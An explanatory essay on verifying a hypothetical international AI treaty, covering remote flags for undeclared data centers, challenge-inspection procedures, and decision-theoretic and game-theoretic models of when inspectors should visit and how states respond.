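# Remote Warning Signs and On-Site Inspection of Suspected AI Facilities

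## How a flag leads to an inspection

An international agreement limiting advanced AI would need a way to check that its members comply. Much of the checking would concern data centers, the large buildings where developers train and run AI systems on thousands of specialised chips. Each member state would report its big sites, which are called *declared facilities*, and inspectors could compare what they find there with the report. An *undeclared facility* is one the state has left out of its report, so someone has to find it before inspectors can check it.

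One way to find suspected AI facilities is to monitor cheaply from a distance and send inspectors only where something looks wrong. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recommend roughly this in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, after reviewing 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and use on-site inspection mostly to investigate anomalies. Their proposal is for a hypothetical AI treaty, as no treaty of this kind exists yet.

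Suppose forty states have joined a treaty under which each must declare its large AI data centers and give notice of any training run (the long calculation that produces an AI model) that uses more than an agreed amount of computation. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, collects the declarations and looks for gaps. A council of member governments makes the political decisions. The reporting rule is plausible. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) works through a very similar rule for the United States and China alone.

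### A building off the list

A *flag* is a remote or indirect sign that a site may be breaking the rules. For example, an analyst at the secretariat might notice in commercial satellite images a long windowless hall outside a provincial town, with a new substation beside it and cooling units along the length of its roof. The hall appears in no declaration, and regional electricity demand jumped at about the time the cooling units were installed. Chips that disappear between seller and buyer can also be a flag, as can a message from an engineer who works at the site.

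A flag alone is weak evidence, because an ordinary cloud data center or a cryptocurrency mine could look similar from above and draw as much power. So the analysts compare sources. Customs records show 20,000 AI chips entering the country, but its declared sites account for only 12,000. Then a member government shares information from its *national technical means*, the satellites, sensors and other intelligence that a state uses independently to check on other states.

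That help is hard to verify because the government will not explain how it knows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence among its six main layers of verification but notes that third parties have trouble confirming it. The paper ranks satellite images lower, as a supplement to layers that range from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. On that ranking, the photograph of the hall could not settle the matter and could only help the secretariat decide where to look next.

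Some treaties have protected this kind of remote monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that prohibit concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Including such protections in a multilateral AI agreement would be new.

Analysts can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a flag or finding against a compliant site. A *missed violation* is a breach that raises no flag or that inspectors fail to find. How much to trust a flag depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of candidate sites that are in breach. If nearly all candidate sites are compliant, even a fairly good detector will flag mostly compliant ones.

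### The state answers, and the council votes

The secretariat now sends a *clarification request*, a formal demand that the state explain what looks suspicious. Sending one takes almost no effort, and an innocent state can often settle the matter at this stage by producing a lease and an equipment list, or by inviting someone to visit. However, a guilty state learns from the request which building has attracted attention.

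In the invented case, the ministry replies after three weeks that the hall belongs to a logistics company and does "industrial computing". Nothing in the letter is obviously false, but it contains no chip count and leaves the 8,000 missing chips unaccounted for.

The ministry might not have replied at all. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also define it as a separate procedural breach. Without such a rule, silence would be the easiest response. But a compliant state with a military secret in the building also has a reason to stay silent, so the agreement will sometimes wrongly presume a violation.

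The matter goes to the council. Because nobody has declared the hall, members need a *challenge inspection*, which is a short-notice visit to a site, declared or not, where somebody suspects a breach. This is an accusation, and governments treat it as one. A *routine inspection*, which is a scheduled or random visit, implies no accusation but is only for declared sites.

The voting rule can then decide whether an inspection happens, even when the evidence and the members' opinions are the same. Under a *blocking vote*, the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, while under an *approving vote* it needs the council's consent. Suppose the council has 21 members and any motion needs 11 votes. Eight members want the inspection, five oppose it, and eight abstain to avoid giving offense. With a blocking vote, the inspection goes ahead because only five members voted to stop it. With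 an approving vote, the request fails because it is three votes short.

Neither rule helps if no government will make the accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical arms, has a challenge procedure that no state has ever invoked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that such procedures go unused when a great power backs the violator, and they want certain anomalies in computing data to trigger an inspection automatically. No single state would then have to make the accusation, but members would have the argument earlier, when they met to decide how sensitive the trigger should be. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list that calibration among the work still to do.

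Each council member's vote depends on an *inspection threshold*, the probability of a breach above which an inspection is worthwhile. Members may never state a number, but a member who votes for an inspection on the available evidence and would have voted against it on half as much is applying a threshold. An *inspection quota*, a cap on the number of inspections in a given period, tends to raise the threshold, because an inspection used on a doubtful site in spring is not available in autumn.

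Disputes over inspection quotas have helped wreck negotiations. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington was asking for seven. The visits mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also had other differences, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checking.

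### Inspectors at the gate

If the vote passes, someone has to carry out the inspection. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other. For thirteen years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Mutual inspection would become unmanageable with forty members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral treaties rely on an organisation's own inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones do (47.4% against 4.9%). They add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

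When a team from the secretariat arrives, it and the host work under *managed access*, rules that let the inspected side shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Here the inspectors need to find out only how many AI chips the hall holds and whether those chips have carried out a training run that the state should have reported. The host covers some screens and fixes the walking route. The inspectors choose racks at random and count the chips. The host refuses to open one room and, after an argument, offers the inspectors the room's electricity readings instead.

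The inspectors' report can have one of three outcomes. They may find the missing chips and the logs of an unreported run, which is a breach. They may find only cryptocurrency machines, in which case the flag was a false alarm and the state is owed some form of apology. Or they may find the chips, but with logs that cover only the past month and electricity readings for the closed room that fit two different explanations. The unresolved case then goes back to the same council, whose members now know more but may agree less. In Daley's version, the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. Members would find that much harder to do once a specific country stood accused.

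### Why not send inspectors straight away

The stages are separate because they serve different purposes and require very different amounts of effort and access. Analysts can examine thousands of buildings remotely without asking permission, but they will remain unsure about many of them. A visit requires trained inspectors and the host's cooperation, and it exposes things the host would prefer to keep private, but it allows inspectors to count the chips.

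Existing agencies already tend to monitor remotely where they can. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities and keeps cameras and seals in place between visits. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, inspectors who worked for an institution used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival state. The stages also give an innocent state several chances to clear itself before inspectors enter its building, but a guilty state can use those weeks to hide evidence.

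AI computing fits this scheme awkwardly. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, so a chemical inspector who finds it has found the violation. But the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next, so finding 8,000 chips does not show a violation. The inspector also has to learn what the chips have computed, and the evidence for that is in logs and code that the host controls.

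A violator also doesn't need a secret building. Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden data centers from unaccounted use of known data centers and from large collections of chips scattered over many places. Satellites can help find a hidden data center, but they are nearly useless for detecting forbidden work inside a declared one, and only slightly more useful for finding chips spread over fifty office basements.

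Inspections can also expose secrets. The models, data and code in a data center may be worth more than the building, and a thief can copy them. Some of the work may be military. Daley, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, notes that access good enough to reassure one side can reveal weaknesses it might exploit later. Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse, because better analysis lets inspectors detect more from the same records but also infer more that they had no need to know. One proposed solution is hardware that can prove cryptographically how a chip has been used without disclosing the work itself. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually succeed, but expect that states could get around both the on-chip methods and the separate monitoring devices until research has made substantial progress.

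Staffing may be just as hard a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI developers. Inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but rules for AI would need continual revision.

### The position in December 2026

No international AI agreement yet gives anyone the right to inspect a data center. In September 2026 the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By November they planned to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed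 on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such a channel could in principle carry a clarification request, but it would not give either country access to the other's data centers.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting that month produced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

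The White House accord of September 2026, which sometimes comes up in discussions of inspections, is a voluntary arrangement between the US government and technology companies, which agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their AI systems behave as designed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Six signatories have since promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, with no date for finishing the audits, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company hires such an auditor to examine its own products, whereas a foreign inspector arrives because another state suspects a breach.

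Support for something closer to inspection comes mainly from elsewhere. On 22 September the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Singapore signed, and a few days later it proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister thought it was too late to ask for a pause but that there was still time to build institutions (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

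By contrast, a White House official said at the start of September that the United States would press the G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Daley's analysis offers one reason a leading state might resist monitoring altogether. The bargain appeals to governments that fear surprise and doubt that a lead will last, but a government that expects its own lead to become permanent would give warning and get nothing in return. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" with incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

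## When a flag is strong enough to justify an inspection

An inspection uses up money and goodwill whatever the inspectors find, and it helps only if the site is in breach and the inspectors notice. For a council member voting on whether to inspect, decision theory reduces the choice to four quantities: the probability of a breach (p), the chance that inspectors find a breach if one exists (q), the loss that finding it would avert (L), and the total loss from the visit itself (c), which includes the money spent and the diplomatic damage of accusing a government.

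If nobody visits, the expected loss is p × L. If inspectors do visit, the treaty's members pay c and still suffer the loss whenever the inspectors miss the breach, which comes to c + p × (1 − q) × L. The visit is the better choice when

p × q × L > c

or, dividing through, when p is greater than c/(qL). That fraction is the inspection threshold.

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace it to work that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published almost fifty years earlier. The doctor compares two mistakes, leaving a sick patient untreated and treating a healthy one. If the first is r times as bad as the second, treatment makes sense once the probability of disease passes 1/(r + 1). For an inspection, failing to visit a site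 in breach is worse than visiting it by qL − c, and visiting a compliant site is worse than leaving it alone by c. So r is (qL − c)/c, and the threshold is again c/(qL).

Treaty drafters can lower the threshold by making visits less offensive. Nuclear inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often under the Additional Protocols, supplementary agreements that give them wider access, than under the older safeguards agreements alone. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points to the much lower political bar for such visits. The formula predicts more frequent inspections when c falls and the evidence stays the same.

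### An invented example

Suppose a secretariat watches 1,000 large data centers, 2 of which are in breach. It correctly flags 90% of sites in breach and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. On average, it flags 1.8 sites in breach and 49.9 of the 998 compliant ones, or about 52 in total. Each flagged site therefore has about a 3.5% chance of being in breach.

Suppose that inspectors detect 80% of the breaches at sites they visit and wrongly accuse 1% of compliant sites. A positive finding then raises the probability of a breach from 3.5% to about 74%, so even inspectors this accurate would be making a false accusation in roughly one of every four positive findings. A clean finding lowers the probability to about 0.7%.

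Whether the council should send inspectors depends on the ratio of L to c. If L is 100 times c, the threshold is 1/(0.8 × 100), or 1.25%, and every flagged site is above it. If L is 20 times c, the threshold is 6.25%, and no site is above it. Two members who agree on all the evidence could therefore vote differently because they disagree about this ratio, without either being mistaken.

The threshold also depends on the 80% chance of detection, and real inspections can have a lower target. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards glossary gives the example of a check on fresh reactor fuel with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. If q were 50%, the threshold in the first case would rise from 1.25% to 2%.

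### How strong the evidence has to be

Analysts usually have degrees of suspicion rather than a clear yes or no, so someone has to decide how much suspicion counts as a flag. Signal detection theory deals with this problem. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with glaucoma. In its example, the pressure in healthy eyes runs from 0 to 40 units and in diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Within that range, lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also alarms more healthy people. In a similar illustration for breast cancer, acting on a 5% probability of cancer might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women, while acting on 2% might catch 95 and alarm 50.

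In the theory, the strength of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence is at a site in breach than at a compliant one. For the invented flag, that is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying the odds of a breach before the flag by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Odds of 2 to 998 become 36 to 998, a probability of 3.5%, as before.

The inspection rule can then take a different form. With b as the base rate, a visit is worthwhile when

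likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × c/(qL − c).

The first factor is the odds against a breach before anyone looked, which are 499 to 1 in the example. The second compares the costs of the two mistakes. Swets and colleagues give a more general version, dating from 1954, that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. The evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 6.3 if L is 100 times c, and at least 33 if L is 20 times c. The flag's ratio of 18 is therefore high enough only in the first case. This must match the result from the earlier form of the rule, since this is the same rule rearranged.

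The rearrangement is useful because it lets analysts estimate how strong the evidence is while leaving the council to judge how dangerous a violation would be and how far to trust the country concerned.

### Fixing the false alarm rate instead

If a council cannot agree on either judgement, it can use the approach of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which requires neither the base rate nor L. The council decides how often it can tolerate a false alarm, then sets the cut-off to catch as many breaches as possible within that limit.

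Verification specialists have thought in terms of false alarm rates for decades. In *SNIF* (2010), a study of a proposed neutrino detector for finding undeclared nuclear reactors, the operator subtracts the expected background from the number of events in the detector and reports a reactor if the remainder passes a critical level, which depends on the false alarm rate the operator accepted in advance. In 1977 an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical goals for its inspections, including a false alarm probability. The group offered the figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, and the agency accepted them as such, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

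Reducing false alarms means missing more violations. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) works through a physics problem in which an analyst must distinguish between two shapes of spectral line. When the analyst demanded decisive evidence, false alarms were rare, but the chance of recognising the line that was there fell below 40%.

For any given false alarm rate, ranking sites by likelihood ratio and flagging from the top down catches the most breaches. Both approaches therefore rank the sites in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff. The fixed rate is probably easier to negotiate, since governments that will never agree on how bad a catastrophe would be might agree to flag no more than 2% of compliant sites. But it is a poor guide to whether a particular visit is worth making, because it would stay at 2% even if violations became ten times as common or ten times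 as dangerous. It is also easy to misread. A 5% false alarm rate means that 5% of compliant sites are flagged, and in the example, 96% of flags are false at that rate.

### A cap on visits

Suppose the treaty now allows only 20 inspections a year, as one draft AI treaty would. The secretariat picks 20 of its 52 flagged sites at random. It could instead have used a stricter flag, which catches only 70% of breaches but wrongly marks only 2% of compliant sites.

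| | Looser flag | Stricter flag |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that trigger the flag | 90% | 70% |
| Compliant sites wrongly marked | 5% | 2% |
| Sites flagged | about 52 | about 21 |
| Chance of a breach at a flagged site | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Breaches found if inspectors visit every flagged site | 72% | 56% |
| Breaches found with 20 visits chosen at random | 28% | 52% |

Without a cap, the looser flag finds more breaches, and the extra visits are just worth making when L is 100 times c. If the looser flag marks every site the stricter one does plus about 30 more, each extra site has a 1.3% chance of being in breach, slightly above the 1.25% threshold.

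Under the cap, a visit to one of those 30 sites replaces a visit to a site with a 6.6% chance of breach. A visit must then be worth at least c plus the value of the best visit it displaces, so the threshold rises to match. The looser flag does better again only when the cap passes about 40 visits a year, because inspectors using the stricter flag run out of flagged sites after about 21.

Much of the harm from a loose flag comes from choosing sites at random. If analysts kept their suspicion scores and inspectors visited the most suspicious sites first, a loose flag would do little harm, because inspectors would never reach the doubtful sites at the bottom of the list. Random choice is politically attractive because a government can accept a visit without conceding that anyone thinks it guilty. In this example, however, inspectors who choose at random miss nearly half the breaches they could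 have found.

Random visits without any flags would do far worse here, though how much worse depends on the number of violations. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) models the inspection of satellites for hidden warheads as random draws from an urn without replacement. By the same reasoning, if 50 of the 1,000 data centers are in breach, 20 random visits have a bit more than an even chance of finding at least one violation. If only 2 are in breach, the chance is about 3%. The satellite study also considers the tradeoff between inspections in space and other methods, and a treaty secretariat would face a similar choice between paying for more visits and paying for better flags.

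### Nobody knows the base rate

The example assumed that 2 sites in 1,000 were in breach. A real secretariat would not know this rate, and might not even know how many candidate sites there are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide drawing more than 10 megawatts, which its compilers thought was probably an undercount. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Neither range includes the cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills whose steady electricity use can look much like a data center's.

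The number of violations is even harder to estimate. Baker finds at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected all of them. That record is encouraging, but so few cases are weak evidence of how often violations occur. The weaker nuclear system that preceded the Additional Protocols repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, so a short list of known cases can also mean that inspectors missed others. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that because the technology is changing quickly, analysts lack the data to specify the relevant probabilities with confidence.

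Choosing a starting probability is politically as well as statistically difficult. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, regard it as an open problem in the search for hidden nuclear plants. To avoid discrimination, they write, a method would have to assume the same figure for every state, "although this hardly reflects reality". A secretariat that used different figures would inspect some members on weaker evidence than others, and those members would object.

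Not knowing the true number of violators matters less than it might seem, at least for large sites. If L is 100 times c, visits to flagged sites are justified as long as that number is above 0.7 in 1,000. If L is 20 times c, it must be above 3.7 in 1,000. In the first case, a council needs only to be fairly sure that the number isn't zero, and doesn't need to settle whether it is 1 or 10.

A flag is less likely to justify inspecting a small site. If 2 of 30,000 small sites were in breach and the flags worked just as well, a generous assumption, they would mark about 1,500 compliant sites, and each flagged site would have a 0.12% chance of being in breach. Sending inspectors would make sense only if L were more than 1,000 times c. These calculations treat the base rate as fixed, but a government deciding whether to cheat will take the threshold into account.

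### Disputes about the size of the loss

Members will probably disagree more bitterly about L than about any other term in the formula, because some of them will think an illegal training run could end in catastrophe. As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero. Once L passes about 5,900 times c, as it does for any member who regards the loss as infinite, the rule justifies visiting all 1,000 sites, including the roughly 948 that raised no flag.

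However, L includes only the expected loss that finding this breach would avert, which is less than the full loss from a catastrophe. It depends on how likely the breach was to end in disaster and on whether anyone would stop the violator afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and don't specify the response. If there would be no response, L is close to zero, however dangerous the technology. The cost c can also vary, since a campaign of inspections that drove several states out of the treaty could do as much harm as the violations it was meant to find.

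Nixon and colleagues suggest a method for doctors who cannot put numbers on how bad each mistake would be. The doctor starts from the probability and works out how much worse one mistake would have to be than the other to justify treatment. In one of their cases, a patient has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. The doctor can then ask whether that is true for illness, public health and money separately, and if the answers agree, the decision is settled.

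For a flagged site at 3.5%, L must be at least 36 times c to justify an inspection. Council members could debate whether averting one such loss is worth risking 36 wasted visits, even if they don't agree on a price for either.

A single threshold for every site may be wrong. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the simple case, where the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent, from the case where they are linked. Data centers seem to fit the linked case. A hall with 100,000 chips is easier to notice than one with 1,000, and a violation there could do more damage, so the larger hall should have the lower threshold.

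### Errors that go together

The 74% figure for a positive finding rests on the assumption that inspectors err as rarely at flagged compliant sites as at other compliant sites. But the features that get a compliant site flagged can also mislead inspectors. A military research center that keeps few logs and lets nobody near the building will look suspicious both from orbit and on the ground. If inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of such sites instead of 1%, the probability of a breach after a positive finding falls to 37%, and the council would be accusing an innocent state more often than not.

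Remote analysts and inspectors can also miss the same breaches. A government that falsifies its electricity records may mislead both. Inspectors would then be most likely to overlook the breaches that raise no flag, so sending a few teams to unflagged sites as a backstop would find fewer breaches than the 80% figure suggests.

Listner and colleagues assume that errors from the five steps of information analysis, from planning to dissemination, are independent when they combine them. The medical literature is more cautious about independence. According to *Bayesian Updating and Sequential Testing* (2020), repeating a screening test on the same patient soon afterwards, perhaps with the same person reading it, may not count as a new observation, and a different kind of test is more reliable. Swets and colleagues add that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its weight.

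In the example, a second flag as good as the first and fully independent of it would raise the probability of a breach from 3.5% to 39%, whereas a second photograph of the same roof would barely change it. A secretariat can mistake related evidence for independent evidence, as when a press report and a tip from a member government both come from one satellite image. An on-site visit is valuable partly because it is a very different kind of test. Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open-source reports to be especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

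### Asking before visiting

A clarification request gives the council a third option between inspecting and doing nothing. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the medical equivalent, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies to tuberculosis. When an imperfect test is available, the doctor has two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

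Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of compliant states answer a request convincingly and 25% of guilty ones do too. About 11 of the 52 flagged sites would remain unexplained, each with a 12% chance of being in breach. With L at 20 times c, the council should now inspect these 11, though before the request it should have refused to inspect any of the 52. The visits fit under the cap of 20 and would find 54% of the breaches, nearly twice as many as 20 random visits among the original 52.

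When L is 100 times c, letters help much less. Sites that answer convincingly still have a 1.1% chance of being in breach, so close to the 1.25% threshold that skipping them saves very little. A letter also gives a site time to hide evidence. If that cuts the inspectors' success rate from 80% to 60%, a council with no cap on visits would do better to go straight to the site when L is 100 times c. When L is 20 times c, asking first would still be worthwhile, provided the letters cost little.

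Adding stages can also make screening worse. *Dynamic screening* (2022) opens with a case in which adding a more accurate second test to an existing one did so, because the combination misidentified more low-risk people as high-risk. In that model, each later stage evaluates the remaining cases afresh. A council could do the same if it judged a ministry's letter without considering the chip count that prompted the request. Port inspections pose a related problem because a shipping container may pass through several sensor stations. *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy* (2015) sets the thresholds at those stations by their effect on the whole system, adding the cost of inspecting to the cost of wrongly stopping or wrongly passing a container. A treaty's thresholds for flagging, asking and visiting also need to be set together.

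### What a clean visit is worth

The sums so far have treated a visit to a compliant site as wasted, which is too harsh. A clean finding takes a flagged site from 3.5% down to 0.7%, below even the lower of the two thresholds, so the secretariat can close the file and turn to something else. The state gets an answer to an accusation that might otherwise have followed it for years. If clearing a compliant site is worth v, the rule becomes

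p × q × L + (1 − p) × v > c.

With L at 20 times c, the council should now inspect the flagged sites if v reaches a little under half of c.

Nuclear safeguards already reward states for a clean record. When the IAEA finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity anywhere in a state that has an Additional Protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It may then apply lighter checks at some of the state's facilities. An AI treaty could offer something similar, which would give compliant governments a reason to welcome inspectors.

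The benefit shrinks if inspectors sometimes accuse innocent states. In Listner and colleagues' model, a false alarm leaves both the state and the inspectorate worse off than if nothing had happened. An inspection that finds no violation also clears only the site visited. If inspectors found only cryptocurrency machines in the unlisted hall outside the provincial town, the 8,000 chips would still be missing, and every other unlisted building in the country would look slightly more suspicious.

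## How inspection changes when the other side is trying to hide

So far, the calculations of how inspectors should respond have assumed a fixed number of violations, 2 in 1,000. But a real government can read the inspection rules before deciding whether to commit a violation. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, deals with this problem. The US government commissioned game theorists to study arms inspection as early as the 1960s.

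### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains g from a breach that nobody detects and loses d if inspectors catch it, both measured against complying. If the chance of detection is D, cheating brings the state (1 − D) × g − D × d on average. Compliance is the better choice when that figure is below zero, which happens when

D > g/(g + d).

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition in terms of the chance that inspectors miss the breach. In the invented example, the looser flag with no cap on visits had a detection rate of 72%, which deters any state whose g is below about 2.6 times d. Capping visits at 20 lowered the rate to 28% and the limit to 0.39 times d. Under the same cap, the stricter flag raised the rate to 52% and the limit to 1.1 times d. So with 20 visits, a state that would gain half as much as it risks losing complies under the stricter flag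 and cheats under the looser one.

If every state complies, the base rate of breaches is zero, and a council that inspects only when the probability of a breach exceeds the inspection threshold will never inspect. But if the council stops inspecting, D falls to zero and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

Avenhaus shows the same circularity with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If everybody paid, the operator would save money by dismissing its inspectors, but then nobody would need to pay. The stable outcome is a *mixed strategy*, in which each side chooses at random with fixed odds. Passengers have nothing to gain from dodging the fare once the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine.

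### A few visits spread over many periods

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) examines how an inspector should use a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods or events, such as seismic signals that might be secret nuclear tests. In the basic game, the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The state sees each inspection as it happens and can commit at most one breach. The inspector scores +1 for catching a breach, −1 for missing one and 0 if the state complies throughout.

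Let V(n, m) be the inspector's average score with n periods and m visits left, when both sides play as well as they can. With no visits left, the state cheats safely, so V(n, 0) = −1. With a visit for every period, it complies, so V(n, n) = 0. In every other case, the score depends on what the two sides do now and on the smaller game that follows.

| | State complies now | State cheats now |
|---|---|---|
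| Inspector visits | V(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
| Inspector stays away | V(n − 1, m) | −1 |

Each side chooses odds that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching, which gives

V(n, m) = [V(n − 1, m) + V(n − 1, m − 1)] / [V(n − 1, m) − V(n − 1, m − 1) + 2].

With two periods and one visit, if the state complies in the first period, the remaining game is worth V(1, 1) = 0 if the inspector still has the visit and V(1, 0) = −1 if the visit has been used. If the inspector visits in the first period with probability x, the average score is −x when the state complies in that period and 2x − 1 when it cheats. These are equal at x = 1/3, so V(2, 1) = −1/3. The state also cheats in the first period with probability 1/3. If it has waited and the inspector has used the visit, it cheats in the second. A breach therefore occurs in five cases out of nine, and the inspector catches only one breach in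 five.

The inspector holds the visit back two times out of three because an unused visit still deters violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution that shows the same restraint over longer periods. With 3 visits in 12 months, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of about 22%, a little below the 25% that spreading the visits evenly would give.

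In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) replace Dresher's scores with general gains and losses. They find that when there are fewer visits than periods, no schedule fully deters a state that can see the visits. In the two-period game, the state can always expect a payoff of g²/(2g + d), which shrinks as the penalty grows but never reaches zero. If the state cannot see the visits, the chance of detection is m/n times the chance that a visit finds the breach, and the simple deterrence condition applies again. One fully accurate visit in two periods then deters any state whose g is below d.

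An annual inspection quota is most dangerous once everyone knows it is used up. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomising device, so that a state could never be sure the last visit of the year had taken place.

Whether inspectors should hold visits back depends on the kind of breach. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm that must dispose of one truckload of toxic waste on each of 20 days. Legal disposal of a load costs half as much as getting caught dumping it, and the inspector can watch on only one day. The inspector should visit on the first day with a probability of one half, because the firm gains by dumping any load unless it faces at least even odds of being caught. In Dresher's game, which allows only one breach in 20 periods, that probability is 1 in 21. A single illegal training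 run resembles Dresher's game, while daily use of a forbidden model is closer to the waste example.

### Announcing the odds

Dresher's scoring counts a caught breach as a win for the inspector. For a treaty, it is still a failure, though a smaller one than a breach that succeeds. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, changed the scoring to reflect this and let the inspector announce the odds of a visit in advance. The state cannot make a similar announcement because it has promised to comply and cannot openly threaten a breach.

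Suppose, in the two-period game, that the inspector loses half as much from a caught breach as from a missed one, and that the state loses as much when caught as it gains when it escapes. Without an announcement, the state cheats in the first period with probability 2/3, and the overall probability of a breach is 7/9. Now suppose the inspector announces that it will visit in the first period with probability 1/3, and uses a roulette wheel to decide. The state then gains nothing by cheating while the visit is still available, and very slightly higher odds of a visit would make complying strictly better. So it waits, and cheats only if the inspector has already used the visit. The probability of a breach falls to 1/3, and the inspector's average loss halves.

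The inspector announces the odds of a visit but keeps the date secret. The random draw must also bind the inspector, who would otherwise prefer to skip the visit once the state is complying. A council that votes on each visit cannot easily promise to follow the draw, particularly if a visit needs the council's approval to go ahead. Automatic selection would make the announced odds believable.

### Inspectors who make mistakes

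False alarms weaken deterrence because they make compliance less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability a, and each accusation costs it h, Avenhaus's condition becomes

D > (g + a × h)/(g + d).

If g equals d and a false accusation hurts a state half as much as a true one, the required detection rate rises from 50% to about 51% when a is 5%, and to 55% when a is 20%. The stricter flag's 52% detection rate is enough in the first case but not in the second.

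False alarms also harm the inspectors, so they would rather leave a compliant state alone. In Avenhaus's model, this makes full compliance unstable when both sides choose at the same time. It becomes stable again if the inspectors always inspect and credibly announce how sensitive their test will be. They have to accept enough false alarms to deter cheating, since a test that never raises a false alarm would also miss every breach.

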